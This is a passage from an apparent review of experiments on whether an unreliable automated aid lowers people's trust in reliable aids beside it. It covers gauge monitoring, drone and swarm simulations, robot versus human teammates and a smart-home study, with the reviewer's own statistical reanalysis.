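The results for misses fitted the model. Students accepted all of the miss-prone aid's alarms and responded to them in 0.37 seconds on average, about as quickly as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They accepted only 82% of the miss-prone aid's correct silences, compared with 92% for the false-alarm-prone aid.

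False alarms reduced compliance, as the model predicts. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to report the same failures. But the false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Students tracked worse before any alarm sounded, and they also tracked worse on trials when the aid stayed silent throughout and nothing failed. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent.

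This conclusion depends on the tracking scores, because the agreement rates show almost no loss of reliance. Students accepted 92% of the false-alarm-prone aid's silences and 93% of the perfect aid's. Students could also have tracked poorly because they were checking the gauge early to prepare for an alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid raised an alarm on nine trials out of ten, so a student who looked early would usually need the reading soon afterwards. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that these students decided more slowly than the other groups. That doesn't rule out preparation, because they might have been even slower if they had not looked early.

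A larger experiment did find separate effects on compliance and reliance. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a flight task and a secondary task with a signalling system. Each person used the system at 90% and at 60% reliability. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some people and mainly misses for others. More false alarms lowered compliance but not reliance, and more misses lowered reliance but not compliance.

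This result is more persuasive about independence than Dixon and colleagues' because the sample was larger, although the lack of a significant effect does not prove that there was no effect. Chancey and Handley also obtained a less expected result from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. Trust ratings accounted for at least part of the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence favoured trust having no such role in the link between misses and reliance. They concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

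People might check a gauge after misses because they know the aid's silence is no longer informative, without feeling any differently about the aid. If so, misses would give them little reason to doubt the aids on other gauges. False alarms, which seem to work through trust, would be more likely to cause a pull-down. The mediation result is only suggestive, since the experimenters measured trust but did not manipulate it. It is also less clear-cut in the high-risk condition, where one component of trust, concerning how the system works, appears to have linked false alarms to reliance as well.

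### The experiment with eight gauges

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published the longer of the two papers, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). According to Rice and colleagues, participants watched eight gauges, and one of the eight aids was either 100% or 70% reliable. At 70%, its errors were false alarms or misses. The condition with eight perfect aids is the control needed to test for the pull-down effect. The conference paper by Tunstall and colleagues describes the same arrangement, with the first aid faulty and the other seven always correct.

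Tunstall and colleagues report that both kinds of error affected the perfect aids, and that false alarms had the larger effect on compliance and reliance. Their abstract omits the sample size, number of trials, means and statistical tests. Rice and colleagues add that the sample was larger than in the earlier gauge experiments, which would make the estimated effect more accurate, but they do not report the estimate. These accounts give too little detail to calculate the spread ratio, or to tell whether the pull-down faded during the session or was stronger on gauges close to the faulty one.

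The two papers very probably report the same data, so a tally of the evidence should count them once. They share two authors, the design, the reliability levels and the main conclusion. Tunstall and colleagues presented their six-page paper at the *17th International Symposium on Aviation Psychology*, held on 6–9 May 2013, and the 22-page journal article appeared in July. Journals usually take longer than two months to review and print an article, so the longer paper was probably finished by the time of the conference. Rice and colleagues also mention only one experiment with eight gauges.

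The reliance result is more surprising, because a neighbouring aid's false alarms made people doubt the perfect aids' silences more than its misses did. If people generalised separately about alarms and silences, misses should have had the larger effect. They did in the single-gauge agreement rates, where misses did more to lower acceptance of correct silences. A loss of general trust explains the eight-gauge result better.

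How to interpret the reliance results depends on how the experimenters measured reliance. If they counted how often participants accepted a perfect aid's "normal" reading, less agreement would be fairly direct evidence of doubt. If they used response times or performance on another task, false alarms could have worsened the scores just by drawing people to the faulty aid's gauge. The abstract also doesn't specify whether misses lowered both reliance and compliance, and it would be equally accurate if they had lowered reliance a little and left compliance unchanged.

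A master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), is the closest later test. Participants monitored two drones and managed a collision-avoidance aid, while Jackson varied one drone's reliability (60% or 90%) and the kind of error. Jackson found that participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone's reliability was low. This supports the pull-down effect in general, but the abstract doesn't compare false alarms with misses, so it can't be used to check the main result with eight gauges.

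### Why false alarms might do more damage

Averaging cannot explain the difference. The faulty aid was 70% reliable whether its errors were false alarms or misses, so the mean for all eight aids was 96.25% in either case, and people who pooled the records accurately would have trusted the perfect aids equally in both. People must either give false alarms more weight than misses or notice more of them.

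Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Someone who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the error at once, but may not discover a miss until the end of the trial, if at all. Overlooked misses would make the faulty aid seem more reliable than it is. If a participant notices only half of its misses, its apparent reliability is 85%, and full pooling lowers the estimate for each perfect aid by 1.875 points, half as much as when the participant notices every error.

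This explanation is more plausible with eight gauges than with one. In the single-gauge experiment, students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, and a red or green flash gave them a further clue on each trial. They must have been aware of most misses, yet the false-alarm-prone aid still harmed overall performance more. A person watching eight gauges could easily overlook a failure that no aid reports. An experimenter could test this by announcing every miss as it happens. If visibility is the reason, the gap between the effects of the two errors should narrow.

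Dixon and colleagues note that false alarms may also be more annoying than misses. An unnecessary alarm interrupts the operator, and the irritation could become dislike of the whole set of aids. This would explain the larger effect on both measures even if participants noticed every miss. An experimenter could separate annoyance from visibility by making false alarms less intrusive, perhaps with a small light instead of a spoken warning, while ensuring that participants still learned of each error.

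Another possibility is that alarms are distracting, whether true or false. In the single-gauge experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times and the miss-prone aid only eight, and Dixon and colleagues proposed making the numbers equal in future work. With eight gauges, the numbers are much closer. If each gauge had 100 events and half were failures, the eight aids together would raise 430 alarms in the false-alarm version, 400 in the control and 370 in the miss version. A difference that small is unlikely to explain much of the result, although alarms from one gauge might be more disruptive when they arrive close together.

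Comparing false alarms with misses doesn't test any of these explanations, since they all predict that false alarms will do more damage. Dixon and colleagues also say that their own explanations need more research and that more than one could be true.

If the experimenters counted reliability over all events, failures must have been very common on the faulty aid's gauge, because an aid can be wrong on 30% of events through misses alone only if its gauge fails on at least 30% of them. Equipment in a working cockpit fails much less often, so a real aid has few chances to miss a failure and many to raise a false alarm. Pilots might rarely learn about an aid's misses, which would make false alarms even more important outside the laboratory. But a single miss could be serious enough to change a pilot's opinion of every aid, and an experiment with harmless errors on simulated gauges can't test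 whether it would.

### What the effect means with seven perfect aids

Rice and colleagues conclude that operators group the aids together regardless of how many there are. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one faulty aid in eight can still cause a pull-down. To show that the number makes no difference, an experimenter would need to give some people two aids and others eight, with the same task and kinds of error, and find equal falls in trust.

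Averaging predicts a small fall in trust when one of eight aids is unreliable, so a pull-down in that case is not evidence against averaging. Only the size of the fall could be, and judging that requires the mean trust levels.

The single-gauge experiment gives some idea of how hard such small falls would be to detect. The averages and t-tests that Dixon and colleagues report imply a standard deviation between students of about 4 percentage points for accepting correct alarms and 9 points for accepting correct silences. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted falls, assuming that participants with eight gauges varied by the same amounts and that agreement drops one point for each one-point drop in estimated reliability.

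| Judgment | Predicted fall | People per group, alarms | People per group, silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 3.75 points | 20 | 90 |
| Partial pooling, w = 0.5 | 1.875 points | 70 | 360 |

A clear effect on reliance in groups of 30 would therefore suggest that the fall was larger than averaging predicts, or that chance had exaggerated it. A larger fall would fit a general dislike of the aids, or people giving extra weight to errors. But the numbers in the table are probably too high, because an average over seven perfect aids should vary less from person to person than a score from one hard-to-read gauge.

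Even a small fall can matter when it affects seven aids. With 100 events on each gauge, a participant who rejects 3.75% of the advice from seven perfect aids rejects about 26 correct recommendations. With two gauges, full pooling leads the participant to reject 15% of the advice from the only perfect aid, or 15 recommendations. Adding reliable aids lowers the share of advice that people reject from each one but raises the total number of correct recommendations they reject, up to a limit of 30.

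## Laboratory experiments with several drones

The aids in the gauge experiments only labelled readings. In 2016 Walliser and colleagues tested whether people also generalise between simulated drones. Each of the four drones flew to a target by itself, and its software labelled the vehicle in a photograph as enemy or friendly. The participant could open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before responding, or accept the label without looking.

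This makes checking much easier to measure than in the gauge experiments. Someone who doubts a drone has to open its photograph, and the computer can record how often and for how long they do. These records can therefore show doubts that the agreement rate does not show.

It is harder to predict whether people will generalise more between drones than between gauges. Each drone has its own place on the map and its own target, which may help people judge the four drones separately. But drones of the same model probably run the same recognition software, so a participant who sees one mistake a friendly truck for an enemy has some reason to expect the same mistake from the others. A gauge reading is either inside its range or outside it, but a photograph can remain ambiguous after the participant has looked at it, so people may not realise that a drone was wrong unless someone tells them.

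### Four drones, one of them inaccurate

The fullest account of the experiment is probably *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a final report on research funded by the US Air Force. Tyler Shaw co-wrote the 2016 paper and includes it in the report's list of publications. The report doesn't explicitly link the paper to the experiment, but their designs match so closely that they should count as one study.

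The participants were 161 students. Three of the four drones were always right, and the fourth was 70% accurate for some students and 100% accurate for the rest. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response, while the others got neither. Combining these conditions produced the four groups needed to test whether information reduces the pull-down.

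Information did not remove the effect. Among students who had the information, those with an inaccurate drone made more errors, checked the software's labels more often and spent longer looking at photographs. They also rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right. These lower ratings are the clearest evidence of a pull-down, because Walliser and colleagues don't specify in their abstract whether the extra errors and checks involved the perfect drones or only the faulty one.

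The lower trust ratings for the perfect drones are hard to justify as caution about a shared fault, because these students knew that three of the drones were perfect and the feedback kept confirming it. Extra checking would be easier to defend, since a student with one faulty drone has to notice which drone sent each photograph and may find it simpler to open them all. But that does not explain why the student would also trust the perfect drones less.

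Shaw reports that students without information, unlike the others, trusted and checked all four drones to a similar degree when one was inaccurate. Full pooling would explain this, but so would a failure to notice the errors. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that students would attribute to the drones in each case.

| How students judge the drones | Inaccurate drone | Each perfect drone beside it | Each drone when all four are perfect |
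|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Full pooling | 92.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Errors go unnoticed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Similar ratings for all four drones rule out the possibility that people noticed the errors and judged each drone separately. To distinguish the other two cases, an experimenter has to compare these ratings with those of uninformed students who had four perfect drones. Shaw presents the group averages only in charts and does not discuss this comparison in the text.

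The two accounts also differ in emphasis. Walliser and colleagues describe the effects in their abstract only for students who had information. Shaw describes a similar pattern of performance in both groups with an inaccurate drone, and interprets the informed group's slightly higher accuracy as a sign of a smaller pull-down. But information may have raised accuracy just as much among students with four perfect drones, as Shaw had predicted.

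The sample was large for this field but too small to show reliably whether information weakened the pull-down effect. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was at least 0.6 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting that information changed the size of the pull-down, the change had to be about 0.9 standard deviations, so information could have helped moderately without producing a significant result.

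Shaw concludes that information brought students closer to component-specific trust but did little to improve their performance. This is plausible because a student can rate the drones accurately when asked and still open photographs out of habit. The students rated the drones after the task, so their ratings can't show whether trust in the perfect drones was recovering by then.

How much people could lose from an error may also affect how much they check. In another experiment, Shaw gave 30 participants $50 each and asked them to defend an area alongside an automated partner. Participants who could lose $40 for a poor score intervened in the partner's zone more often than those who could lose $10. The partner controlled four drones but acted as a single teammate, so the experiment did not test the pull-down effect. Still, the result suggests that people in real operations might check reliable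 drones more than students in a simulation do. Training could have the opposite effect, since fighter pilots distinguished reliable drones from unreliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

### Drones that look different

All four drones did the same job, so Shaw proposed testing whether people would generalise less between drones of different kinds. Kluck and four colleagues, including Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, published such an experiment in 2018. As Lopez and colleagues describe it, half the participants identified targets with four similar-looking drones, and the other half with drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance both pointed to system-wide trust in each group.

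Lopez and colleagues think the participants probably noticed the differences but still saw each drone as "just another UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle). On this view, people judge aids separately only if they see them as fundamentally distinct, and a new colour is not enough to achieve this. The separate voices in their own smart-home experiment may have been more effective because they made each room's aid seem like a different assistant.

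But participants may also have generalised for a good reason, since four drones with different colours and wings could all run the same recognition software. Shaw makes the related point that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the parts of a system function differently. A better test of whether people respond to a shared cause would keep the drones' appearance constant and tell half the participants that each drone's software came from a different company.

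The result also doesn't show whether appearance changed the size of the effect. Participants could show system-wide trust in both groups even if the pull-down was twice as large with similar drones. Lopez and colleagues give no sample size, reliability levels or averages, so readers can't calculate a spread ratio for either group from their summary. The study extends the 2016 result to drones of varied appearance, but the two research teams shared too many members for it to count as an independent replication.

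### Attention to displays of unequal reliability

An operator who trusts three aids to different degrees should check the least reliable one most often. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, tested this with 96 participants and three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each participant experienced both high and low workload. The researchers recorded how many of the automation's errors participants caught and used eye tracking to measure where they looked.

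Participants looked at the three displays about equally throughout the experiment. They also caught a similar share of the errors on each display, and fewer errors overall when the workload was high. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people default to system-wide trust when they monitor several displays.

Equal attention was a poor use of the participants' time. If each display handled 100 events, the three would make 30, 15 and 5 errors. Someone who divides their attention equally gives the display that makes 10% of the errors as much attention as the one that makes 60%.

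This does not show that the 70% display reduced trust in the 95% one. The abstract mentions no trust ratings and no group with three reliable displays. People might have looked at the best display just as often if the others had been equally good, because scanning from one display to the next is an easy routine. They may also have struggled to tell the displays apart. Over 40 events, an 85% reliable display makes six errors and a 95% reliable one makes two, a small difference that a busy person might miss. Lopez and colleagues count the experiment as a replication of the pull-down effect, but the result is better described as a failure to tell the aids apart.

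The experiment is more useful for explaining why false alarms might reduce trust more than misses do. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that people overlook 20% of false alarms and 50% of misses. An aid that is 70% reliable would then seem 76% reliable if all its errors were false alarms and 85% reliable if they were all misses. Someone who pooled the aids' records would therefore trust the aids beside it less if its errors were false alarms. The difference in what participants noticed supports the idea that false alarms are simply more visible, although the experiment did not test whether noticing more of them leads to a larger pull-down.

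It is unclear how much the participants knew about military systems. Foroughi and colleagues list one author at the US Military Academy at West Point, but that is not evidence that the participants were cadets.

### Two drones and a collision-avoidance aid

Jackson completed the 2026 thesis at Old Dominion University under Yusuke Yamani. It is a valuable test because other groups ran the gauge experiments and the four-drone studies. Jackson varied the reliability of one drone (60% or 90%) and the kind of error. One factor varied within participants and the other between them, but the abstract doesn't specify which.

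Jackson found a pull-down in both trust and use. The extra work of dealing with an unreliable drone could explain why participants used the perfectly reliable one less, but it is a weaker explanation for why they also trusted it less.

Jackson compared the effect of a 60% reliable drone with that of a 90% reliable one, which gives a smaller contrast than a comparison with a perfect drone would. Under full pooling, a participant would estimate the perfect drone's reliability at 80% beside the 60% drone and at 95% beside the 90% drone, a difference of 15 points. If a control group used two perfect drones, the predicted difference would be 20 points. The thesis would therefore underestimate the full pull-down if the 90% drone also reduced trust in its neighbour. The abstract gives no sample size, averages or statistical tests, so the actual difference could be much larger or smaller than either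 prediction.

Jackson's abstract doesn't compare false alarms with misses. Jackson may have found no significant difference between them, but the omission doesn't establish this. Even if the paper did report no significant difference, readers would need a confidence interval to judge whether the experiment could have detected an effect like the one in the eight-gauge study.

Jackson presents multitasking and the effects of different errors as gaps in earlier research. This overstates how new the questions were, since Keller and Rice's participants had already monitored gauges while flying, and the eight-gauge experiment had compared the two types of error. But the early gauge findings were based on how people used the aids, so Jackson's trust ratings add a new kind of evidence.

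The abstract reports trust only in the drones, but the collision-avoidance aid that participants also managed could provide a further test. It does a different job from the drones, so participants would have less reason to suspect that it shared a fault with them. If trust in it fell as much as trust in the perfect drone, people would seem to have lost confidence in the whole set of aids. It would suggest that they generalise mainly between aids of the same type if only trust in the drone fell.

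### Why a rating of a whole swarm is not enough

In some experiments with several drones, participants rate their trust in the automation as a whole rather than in each drone. For the data set used in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), participants steered four drones and looked for threats in their images. The drones shared a system reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. Such an experiment can show how trust changes with reliability, but it can't test the pull-down effect because the drones share one reliability level and aren't rated separately.

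The same problem arises with swarms, in which many robots coordinate by responding to their neighbours. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues gave 23 people simulated swarms of 256 robots searching for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, and they earned 10 cents for each target it found. After each trial, they rated the swarm as a whole.

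Participants rated the swarm's trustworthiness at an average of 3.67 on a five-point scale when 5% of the robots failed and 3.09 when half did. They intervened after an average of 33 seconds in the first case and 14 in the second, which might suggest less patience with a badly damaged swarm. Neither trend was statistically significant, and Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small because the pandemic had halted data collection.

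An earlier study by August Capiola's team did find an effect. Hamdan and colleagues report that its participants, who only watched recordings of swarms, were more willing to rely on a swarm when fewer of its robots had failed. The recordings gave everyone the same experience, but participants in the later study steered the swarm and so changed what it did next, which may have made their ratings more variable.

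Even a large and significant fall in these ratings would not establish a pull-down. Suppose half the robots stop working and the rest are perfect. An operator who judges each robot separately would rate 128 of them at 100 and the other 128 at 0, for an average of 50. An operator who pools completely would rate every robot at 50, and the average would be the same. This holds for any amount of pooling. If m is the mean reliability of the robots and w the weight that the operator gives to it, the average estimate is

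(1 − w) × m + w × m = m

The weight cancels out, so the rating of the whole swarm contains no information about it. An operator could give the swarm a poor rating and still fully trust each working robot.

Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2021), in *Is something amiss?*, note that the swarms with the most failed robots collected the most, yet people were least willing to trust them in future tasks. Visible failures seem to have mattered more than results, so people may not rate swarms by their average reliability. This could resemble the general dislike described earlier, but it could equally be a judgment about the failed robots, since participants could not rate the others separately.

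In a swarm, one robot's failure can also make its neighbours perform worse. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes simulations in which a single failed drone pulled the swarm off course. Trust in the swarm was about 2 out of 5 in both scenarios, and about 4 when software limited the failed drone's influence. Losing trust in a working drone would have been reasonable here, because the failed one had pulled it off course. The pull-down effect is a concern mainly when the reliable aid still works as well as before.

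An experimenter could ask about one working drone in a damaged swarm, but many participants might not know which drones were working. In the two scenarios, only 11% and 17% of participants identified the failed drone from its own movements, while 51% and 41% noticed something wrong with the group around it. Labelling a working drone on the screen would help, if the experimenter also labelled the same drone in an undamaged swarm for comparison.

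Separate ratings are more practical with a few drones. In the *TIP* (2023) experiment, two people searched for threats with two drones, and each person rated both drones after every session. Repeated ratings could show whether a loss of trust in a reliable drone fades as the drone builds up a good record. But each participant worked with only one drone per session and had to judge the other secondhand. A change in the rating of the other drone could therefore reflect the participant's opinion of their human teammate as well as any influence from their own drone's errors.

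## Experiments with mixed or opposite effects

In the drone experiments, all the aids were machines. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, compared pairs of machines with pairs of people, and the direction of the effect seemed to depend on whether the aids were machines or people. Ross finished this dissertation a year before Keller and Rice published their two-gauge experiment, and it is the first test with enough published numbers to calculate a spread ratio.

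### Robot and human teammates in a search task

In the main experiment, 329 people took part in a simulated search of an office building by ground vehicles. Most of them watched two video feeds at once. Each short clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room, and for each feed a teammate recommended an answer, which participants could accept or ignore. After 60 trials, which took about ten minutes, they rated their trust in each teammate on a nine-point scale.

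Some participants believed that their teammates were two robots of the same model, and others believed that they were two different robots. A third of the participants believed that they were working with two students who had done the task earlier. The students' photographs were composites of many faces. A computer program supplied the recommendations in every case.

The teammates were 75% or 95% reliable. Ross chose these levels after an experiment with a single aid, in which people without help got about 82% of the clips right, so a 75% teammate was worse than the average participant working alone. In some pairs both teammates were 75% reliable, in some both were 95% reliable, and in the rest there was one of each. Each combination of reliability and teammate type had about 33 people. Another group worked without recommendations.

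This design includes the control needed to test the pull-down effect, because the 95% teammate appears both with an equally reliable partner and with a less reliable one. It also includes the second control group needed to test for pooling, which has two poor teammates. The table gives the average trust ratings.

| Teammates | 95% beside 95% | 95% beside 75% | 75% beside 75% | 75% beside 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
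| Two people | 6.65 | 7.21 | 5.40 | 6.30 |
| Two different robots | 7.34 | 6.64 | 5.71 | 6.15 |
| Two similar robots | 7.21 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 5.67 |
| All types together | 7.07 | 6.84 | 5.59 | 6.03 |

Across all types, trust in the better teammate fell by about a quarter of a point, which was not significant. Trust in the worse teammate rose by almost half a point, which was significant on a one-tailed test. Ross's abstract reports a "biasing effect" on trust, and the clearest overall change was that people trusted a poor teammate more when it was beside a good one.

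The overall average combines changes in opposite directions. Trust in the better robot fell when it was paired with a worse one, by 0.70 points if the robots were different (p = .036) and by 0.58 if they were similar (p = .07, one-tailed). Trust in the better human teammate rose by 0.56 points, but this could easily be chance (p = .16). Ross nevertheless calls the rise significant when discussing the results.

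Combining the two robot groups gives stronger evidence, although Ross did not plan that comparison. The published averages and standard deviations give a fall of about 0.64 points for robots and a gap of about 1.2 points between robots and people, each roughly two and a half times its standard error. This is fairly good evidence that a pull-down occurred between robots and that human teammates did not suffer the same loss. The evidence that a human teammate gained is weak.

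The spread ratio is about 0.6 for different robots and 0.4 for similar ones. For people it is −1.6, but that figure means little because trust in the worse human teammate was only 0.35 points lower than trust when both teammates were good.

Pooling predicts that the worse aid will gain as the better one loses. The different robots fit this pattern. The similar robots do not, because the better one lost trust and the worse one gained almost none, which is closer to what general dislike predicts. This is odd, since two robots of the same model are the likeliest to share software and people had most reason to pool them. Ross had expected similar robots to influence each other most and people to influence each other least. But groups of 33 are too small to distinguish a fall of 0.70 from one of 0.58, so the experiment can't show whether similarity made any difference. (Kluck and colleagues later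 found system-wide trust with both similar and dissimilar drones.)

### Agreement fell slightly for the better teammate

Participants' behaviour showed a different pattern from their ratings. They agreed with the 95% teammate on 85% of trials when its partner was equally good and on 83% when its partner was worse, a pull-down effect that was only just significant. They agreed with the 75% teammate on about 77% of trials with either partner, so it gained nothing from being paired with a better one.

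The fall in agreement amounts to about one extra rejection in 60 recommendations. It was similar for all three types of teammate, and too small to be reliable for any one type alone. Participants seem to have agreed slightly less often even with the better human teammate, whose trust rating rose.

Ross suggests that working with two unequal teammates may make people more willing to disagree with both. The timing of the measures could also matter, because participants rated trust once, at the end, while agreement was measured across all trials. A few cautious decisions early on would lower the agreement rate without necessarily affecting the final rating. Extra workload is a less likely explanation, because participants reported about the same workload however reliable their teammates were.

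### Errors that were easy to notice

Ross also tested whether obvious errors do more harm. An earlier group of participants had identified what was in each clip without help, and Ross counted an error as more obvious if most of them had found the clip easy. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to accept the same teammate's next recommendation, which was always correct. This analysis covers only the 75% teammates, because a programming mistake left the 95% teammates with no errors on the hardest clips.

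Obvious errors reduced participants' agreement with human teammates more than their agreement with robots, the reverse of what Ross had predicted. Participants may have attributed a person's simple mistake to carelessness and a robot's to a glitch. They also accepted only 80% of the recommendations that followed a false alarm, compared with 95% of those that followed a miss. This is consistent with the eight-gauge experiment, in which false alarms did more damage than misses.

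These results don't show that an obvious error spreads distrust to the other teammate, because Ross measured later agreement only with the teammate that made the error. Both teammates gave a recommendation on every trial, so researchers could test this with the same data by comparing how often participants accepted the other teammate's advice just after an obvious error and just after a subtle one.

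The gauge experiments and the four-drone studies had no human teammates, so they don't repeat Ross's comparison. Lopez and colleagues cite Ross selectively, as earlier evidence that people trust a reliable subsystem more when it has an unreliable partner. Ross found that people trusted a reliable machine less when its partner was unreliable. The only reliable teammates whose ratings rose were the supposed students, and that rise was not significant.

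### The smart-home experiment

Lopez and colleagues found no significant pull-down effect. The result was a surprise, so they needed a precedent for it. *Trust Strategies in Consumer Multiple-Component Systems*, apparently a plan for the same experiment, had proposed that giving automation names and voices might weaken the effect.

The table shows participants' average trust, out of 100, after block 1 (12 trials with four perfect aids) and block 2 (48 trials with a faulty living-room aid).

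| Room | One voice, block 1 | One voice, block 2 | Four voices, block 1 | Four voices, block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty in block 2) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

When the whole house used one voice, trust in the three reliable aids rose by about 19 points on average while trust in the faulty one fell by 26, a spread ratio of about −0.7. When each room had its own voice, trust in the faulty aid fell by 21 points and trust in the others fell by about 3, a ratio of about 0.15. The changes in trust in the reliable aids were significant only with one voice.

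Lopez and colleagues describe the one-voice result as system-wide trust, in their broad sense of the term. A 2019 master's thesis from Clemson University, where they worked, almost certainly covers the same experiment, so the thesis and the article should count as one. The thesis concludes that neither group showed a pull-down. The two descriptions are compatible, but the thesis's wording is more useful for judging whether a faulty aid makes people distrust the aids beside it.

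### Was the rise a contrast effect?

A contrast effect is possible here because the starting trust ratings had plenty of room to rise. After 12 trials with perfect aids, people rated their trust in them at only about 45 out of 100.

Limited experience with the aids may help explain why participants trusted even perfect ones so little. Participants let each room's aid control the lights on only about 35% of trials, or roughly four times in the first block, and an aid gave feedback only when someone used it. Many participants had therefore seen very little of what the aids could do. They may also have taken a question about how far they "did" trust an aid to be partly about how much they had used it.

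The second block gave participants far more evidence about the reliable aids. With one voice, the average participant used each reliable aid about 24 times in that block, and it succeeded every time. That alone could have raised trust, even if the living-room aid had kept working. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have been adjusting their trust to what the reliable aids could do. They prefer the system-wide explanation because the ratings changed as another aid got worse. But the ratings also changed as people gained experience, and the experiment had no group with four perfect aids throughout to separate the two explanations.

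If trust in such a group had risen from 45 to 50, the one-voice participants' score of 65 would have reflected a contrast effect of 15 points. If trust had risen to 80 instead, the same score would have reflected a pull-down of 15 points that looked like a gain.

The missing group matters just as much for the four-voice result, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as component-specific trust. In the second block, these participants used each reliable aid about 17 times and it never made an error, yet they trusted it no more than before. If a group with four perfect aids would have come to trust them more, then the faulty aid kept trust from rising, and separate voices did not prevent the pull-down.

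Even taken at face value, the four-voice result is compatible with some pooling. One aid at 60% among four lowers their mean reliability by 10 points, so under full pooling the estimate for each reliable aid should also fall by 10 points. Participants' ratings had standard deviations of 36 to 41 points. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, the margin of error on the change for one room would be about 12 points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a 10-point fall.

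### Did the number of voices change what people did?

Lopez and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of voices on how use of the aids changed between blocks. Across all participants, use of the living-room aid fell and use of the others rose.

The difference between the groups wasn't significant, but their averages look different. Use of the reliable aids rose from about 34% of trials to 51% with one voice, but stayed close to 35% with four. Use of the faulty aid fell in both groups, from 35% to 28% with one voice and to 22% with four. So the rise in use of the reliable aids came from the participants whose trust also rose. This pattern may be due to chance, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two groups behaved the same way.

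On these averages, the one-voice participants saw each reliable aid succeed about seven more times in the second block. This weakens another of Lopez and colleagues' arguments, that differences in experience with the aids can't explain the differences in trust because use was similar. Seeing more successes could have raised trust, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who trust an aid more will use it more and then see it succeed more often.

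Lopez and colleagues also suggest that human-like features might explain why trust in the reliable aids rose in the smart home but fell in earlier experiments. Ross's results with human teammates seem to support this explanation, but Ross's participants dealt with two separate people, while the rise in the smart home occurred with a single assistant. The four-voice system was also at least as human-like as the one-voice system, yet trust in its reliable aids did not rise.

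More specifically, the single assistant may have gained credibility by reporting its failures. When the living-room lights went wrong, it said it had not been able to adjust them correctly, and the same voice then reported success in the bedroom. Listeners might reasonably have concluded that its reports were honest and that the problem was confined to one room. Replacing the spoken reports with a neutral error light would test this.

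### Does the effect depend on having a choice?

In a 2020 review of trust in systems with several components, Jeremy Lopez and Richard Pak offered a broader explanation for the conflicting results. They wrote that the experiments that found system-wide trust tended to give people little "decisional freedom", or flexibility in deciding how to use the automation. Participants in those experiments had time limits, a hard main task or a second task, which may have left them little choice but to use the aids.

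In the smart home, by contrast, participants worked at their own pace, faced no penalty for mistakes, and rated their confidence in doing the job without help at over 90 out of 100. Lopez and colleagues propose that people with this much freedom may adopt either kind of trust, while people with little freedom can adopt only system-wide trust.

Some of the other evidence fits the proposal. In John Lee and Neville Moray's pasteurisation-plant experiments of 1992 and 1994, participants could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and a fault in one did not reduce trust in the others. But participants also returned for several sessions, so experience could explain the result equally well. Ross told participants that using the recommendations was optional, but they were busy with two video feeds and a time limit, and rated their workload at about 70 out of 100. The proposal would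 predict the pull-down that occurred between robots under these conditions.

Other results are harder to explain by workload. Rice and Geels removed the tracking task from the gauge experiment and still found a largely system-wide pattern, though monitoring four gauges may have been demanding enough by itself. The survey by Rice and colleagues is more difficult to reconcile with this explanation, because its participants only imagined a fault and had no task to perform.

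The proposal also combines two ideas that predict different things. A busy person may lack the attention to keep a separate record for each aid, and would then give them similar ratings. A person who has no alternative to the aids may know which one is faulty but be unable to act on that knowledge. That person would keep using the reliable aids as before, so a lack of choice should make a pull-down harder to see in behaviour, even if it appeared in the ratings.

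An experimenter could separate these ideas by varying, in the same experiment, whether participants have a second task, whether they may do the work by hand, and whether one aid is faulty or all are perfect. If the pull-down depends on attention, the faulty aid should lower trust in the other aids more when there is a second task, whether or not people can refuse the aids. If it depends on choice, the pull-down should be larger when people must use the aids, even with no second task.

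Every participant would need to see each aid's results, even on trials they did by hand. Otherwise, people who are free to avoid a faulty aid will see fewer of its errors, which could by itself explain a smaller pull-down. In the smart-home experiment, the average participant used the living-room aid only 11 to 13 times after it became unreliable and so saw about four or five errors, far fewer than someone forced to use it on all 48 trials would see.

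The experiment would also have to be large. If taking away people's choice increased the pull-down by half a standard deviation, an experimenter would need about 500 participants across the eight groups for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

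## Fighter pilots in a high-fidelity simulator

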